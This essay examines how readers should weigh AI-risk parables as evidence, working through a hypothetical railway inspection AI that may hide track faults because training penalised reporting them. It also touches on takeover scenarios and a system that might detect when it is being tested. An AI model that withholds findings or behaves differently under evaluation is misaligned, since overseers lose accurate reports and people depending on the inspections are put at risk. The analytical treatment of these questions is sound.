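Suppose a railway company uses an AI system to inspect its track, and an engineer there thinks there is a 20% chance that it is withholding some of the faults it finds. Her odds are 1 to 4. A colleague who knows nothing about the system then tells her this story:

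A village paid its night watchman a silver coin for every night he reported no thieves. He reported none for a year, and the villagers praised his sharp eyes. When they opened the granary that winter, it was empty.

Her colleague would have been about as likely to tell the story if the system were honest, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, say 1.01 to allow for the chance that he has heard a rumour. Her odds become 1.01 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 20.2%. How well he tells the story makes no difference, because good storytellers can write about both true and false claims.

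But the story also makes her wonder what the company rewarded its system for. She looks up the training records and finds that the system lost points for every fault it reported. Suppose 60% of systems that withhold faults were trained this way, compared with 20% of systems that don't withhold them. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, so her odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 43%. The evidence came from the records, but she might not have checked them without the story.

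Over the next week, nine more colleagues tell her similar stories, such as one about a nurse paid for quiet wards and another about a shepherd paid for reporting no wolves. If she multiplied her odds by 3 for each of the ten stories, they would reach 59,049 to 4, and she would be more than 99.99% sure that the system was withholding faults. But the stories share one premise, that people paid to report nothing will report nothing, and she has already counted what she learned by checking it. Ten newspapers that reprint one witness's account provide no more evidence than one. A story with a different premise might deserve separate attention, such as one in which the watchman holds the only key to the granary. She could then check whether anyone else inspects the track.

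Many people who write AI parables read one another's work, so LessWrong's collection of 53 parables and fables does not amount to 53 separate reasons to worry. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* allows that a story can count as one person's opinion, at most, if it reflects its author's own forecast.

### Dull disasters

The stories people hear are also an unrepresentative sample of what could happen. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom pointed out that most people get their ideas about the future from films, television and novels. If these shape which scenarios seem realistic, people will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, which he called "good-story bias". Few people would want to watch a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation takes over, his example, but that may be much more probable than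 heroes driving off an invasion of robot warriors.

A reader who accepts this should give more weight to dull possibilities and less to dramatic ones. Bostrom thought this might also raise the estimated total probability of human extinction, since some of the neglected possibilities are deadly. But he described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous, and warned that biases about personal risks might not apply to human extinction.

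*Governing Boring Apocalypses* similarly argues that a catastrophe need not begin with a single dramatic event. It may come from interacting social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would not seem worth attention on their own. In an AI version, thousands of companies might hand small decisions over to software until nobody could take them back. This sequence has no villain or obvious climax, which may be why it is harder to turn into a parable than a scenario involving an owl's egg.

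Good-story bias doesn't always count against AI takeover. Yudkowsky complained that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies winning a long war, when he was worried about a superintelligence that would win almost at once. His scenario would make a worse film, so correcting for the bias, as Bostrom suggests, makes it more plausible relative to the robot armies. The bias also doesn't justify dismissing a scenario because it sounds like science fiction. A claim that resembles a film may seem too familiar to one reader and too silly to another, but neither reaction is evidence about machines. Nor is a scenario more likely to be true just because it is dull, since most dull scenarios never happen.

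### A procedure for readers

A reader can use these corrections on almost any parable in a few minutes:

1. State the moral in one sentence.
2. List the premises it needs, including any the story leaves out.
3. Vary the details.
4. Write the opposite story, and make it believable.
5. Ask what observation would decide between the two.

The moral of the watchman's story might be that an AI system will hide problems if its training rewards it for reporting few of them.

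The story supports that claim only if the watchman knew about the thieves and kept quiet because of the coin, nobody else looked in the granary, and training an AI system is enough like paying a man. But nothing in the story shows that the watchman saw anybody. He might have slept all year or been the thief himself, or rats could have eaten the grain.

A reader can test a vivid story by changing its details. Suppose a village pays a watchman a coin for each night he reports no thieves at the granary, and the reader suspects he will hide thefts. If she still suspects him when the village pays a flat wage, the coin was not what made her suspicious. If the village pays him a coin for every thief he reports, he may start inventing thieves, which suggests that a reward can distort reports in either direction. If he guards a shed of old flowerpots instead of a granary, his silence is just as likely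 but much less upsetting. A reader who thinks his silence is less likely because the goods are worth less has confused how bad the outcome is with how likely it is.

In the opposite story, another village pays its watchman in the same way, but an elder counts the sacks every month. The watchman reports two thieves in his first winter because he would rather lose a few coins than his job. This story is at least as believable as the original, and comparing the two shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone checks.

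Hirt and Markman's experiments support this step. People explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the second was not its opposite, apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities. The effect depended on whether people found the alternative plausible, so an unconvincing opposite story may do little good. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns that planners are more likely to cling to their first estimate of a risk when they work from a single scenario.

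Engineers could get the deciding observation for the railway fairly easily. They could loosen bolts on a closed stretch of track and count how many the system reports. They could also train two copies, rewarding one for reporting few faults and the other for reporting faults correctly. If both copies detected the loose bolts but only the first didn't report them, that would strongly support the moral. If both reported nearly all of them, the engineer should lower her 43%, though less so if the system could detect that it was being tested. Many parables about superintelligence can't be tested this way yet, but the reader can look for a premise that researchers can test on existing systems, and be less confident about the rest.

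Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on readers of parables, but brief training can improve people's judgments of probability. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. Less than an hour of training in avoiding common biases made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than those of untrained people.

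### Does discounting go too far?

A critic could reply that people ignore dangers they can't picture, and that a story may be the first thing that makes them take an abstract danger seriously. If so, a reader who discounts the story will go back to ignoring the danger.

Some of the evidence supports the critic. Szpunar and Schacter's students at first rated unpleasant meetings as less plausible than neutral ones, but the difference disappeared after they had imagined the meetings four times. Perhaps they had been too optimistic at first. Marcus had objections to *AI 2027*, but he mostly approved of its aim of frightening people into action, because he thought too many were passive about AI. He also worried that the scenario would backfire by helping AI companies raise money and encouraging the United States and China to race each other.

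Concrete detail can also improve a plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that many proposals for governing advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. This is a good use of a story because a plan can fail at a single step. If nobody can explain how inspectors would get into a secret data centre, the proposal has a problem, regardless of how likely the rest of the story is.

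The critic is right that a story can be a good reason to start thinking about a danger, but it is a poor way to decide how probable the danger is. Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible or set limits on its probability, but that relying on them as the main way to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading. It may help if one person imagines the danger and another estimates its probability, as when an insurer prices cover for a disaster that somebody else has imagined.

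A reader who discounts a story may still have reason to act. Suppose a novel about a flood leaves a woman thinking her own house has a 30% chance of flooding, and she lowers that to 3% after examining the story's assumptions. If a flood would cost her £200,000, her expected loss is still £6,000, so a £500 barrier that would keep the water out is well worth buying. At 0.1%, her expected loss would be £200, and the barrier would cost more than it saved.
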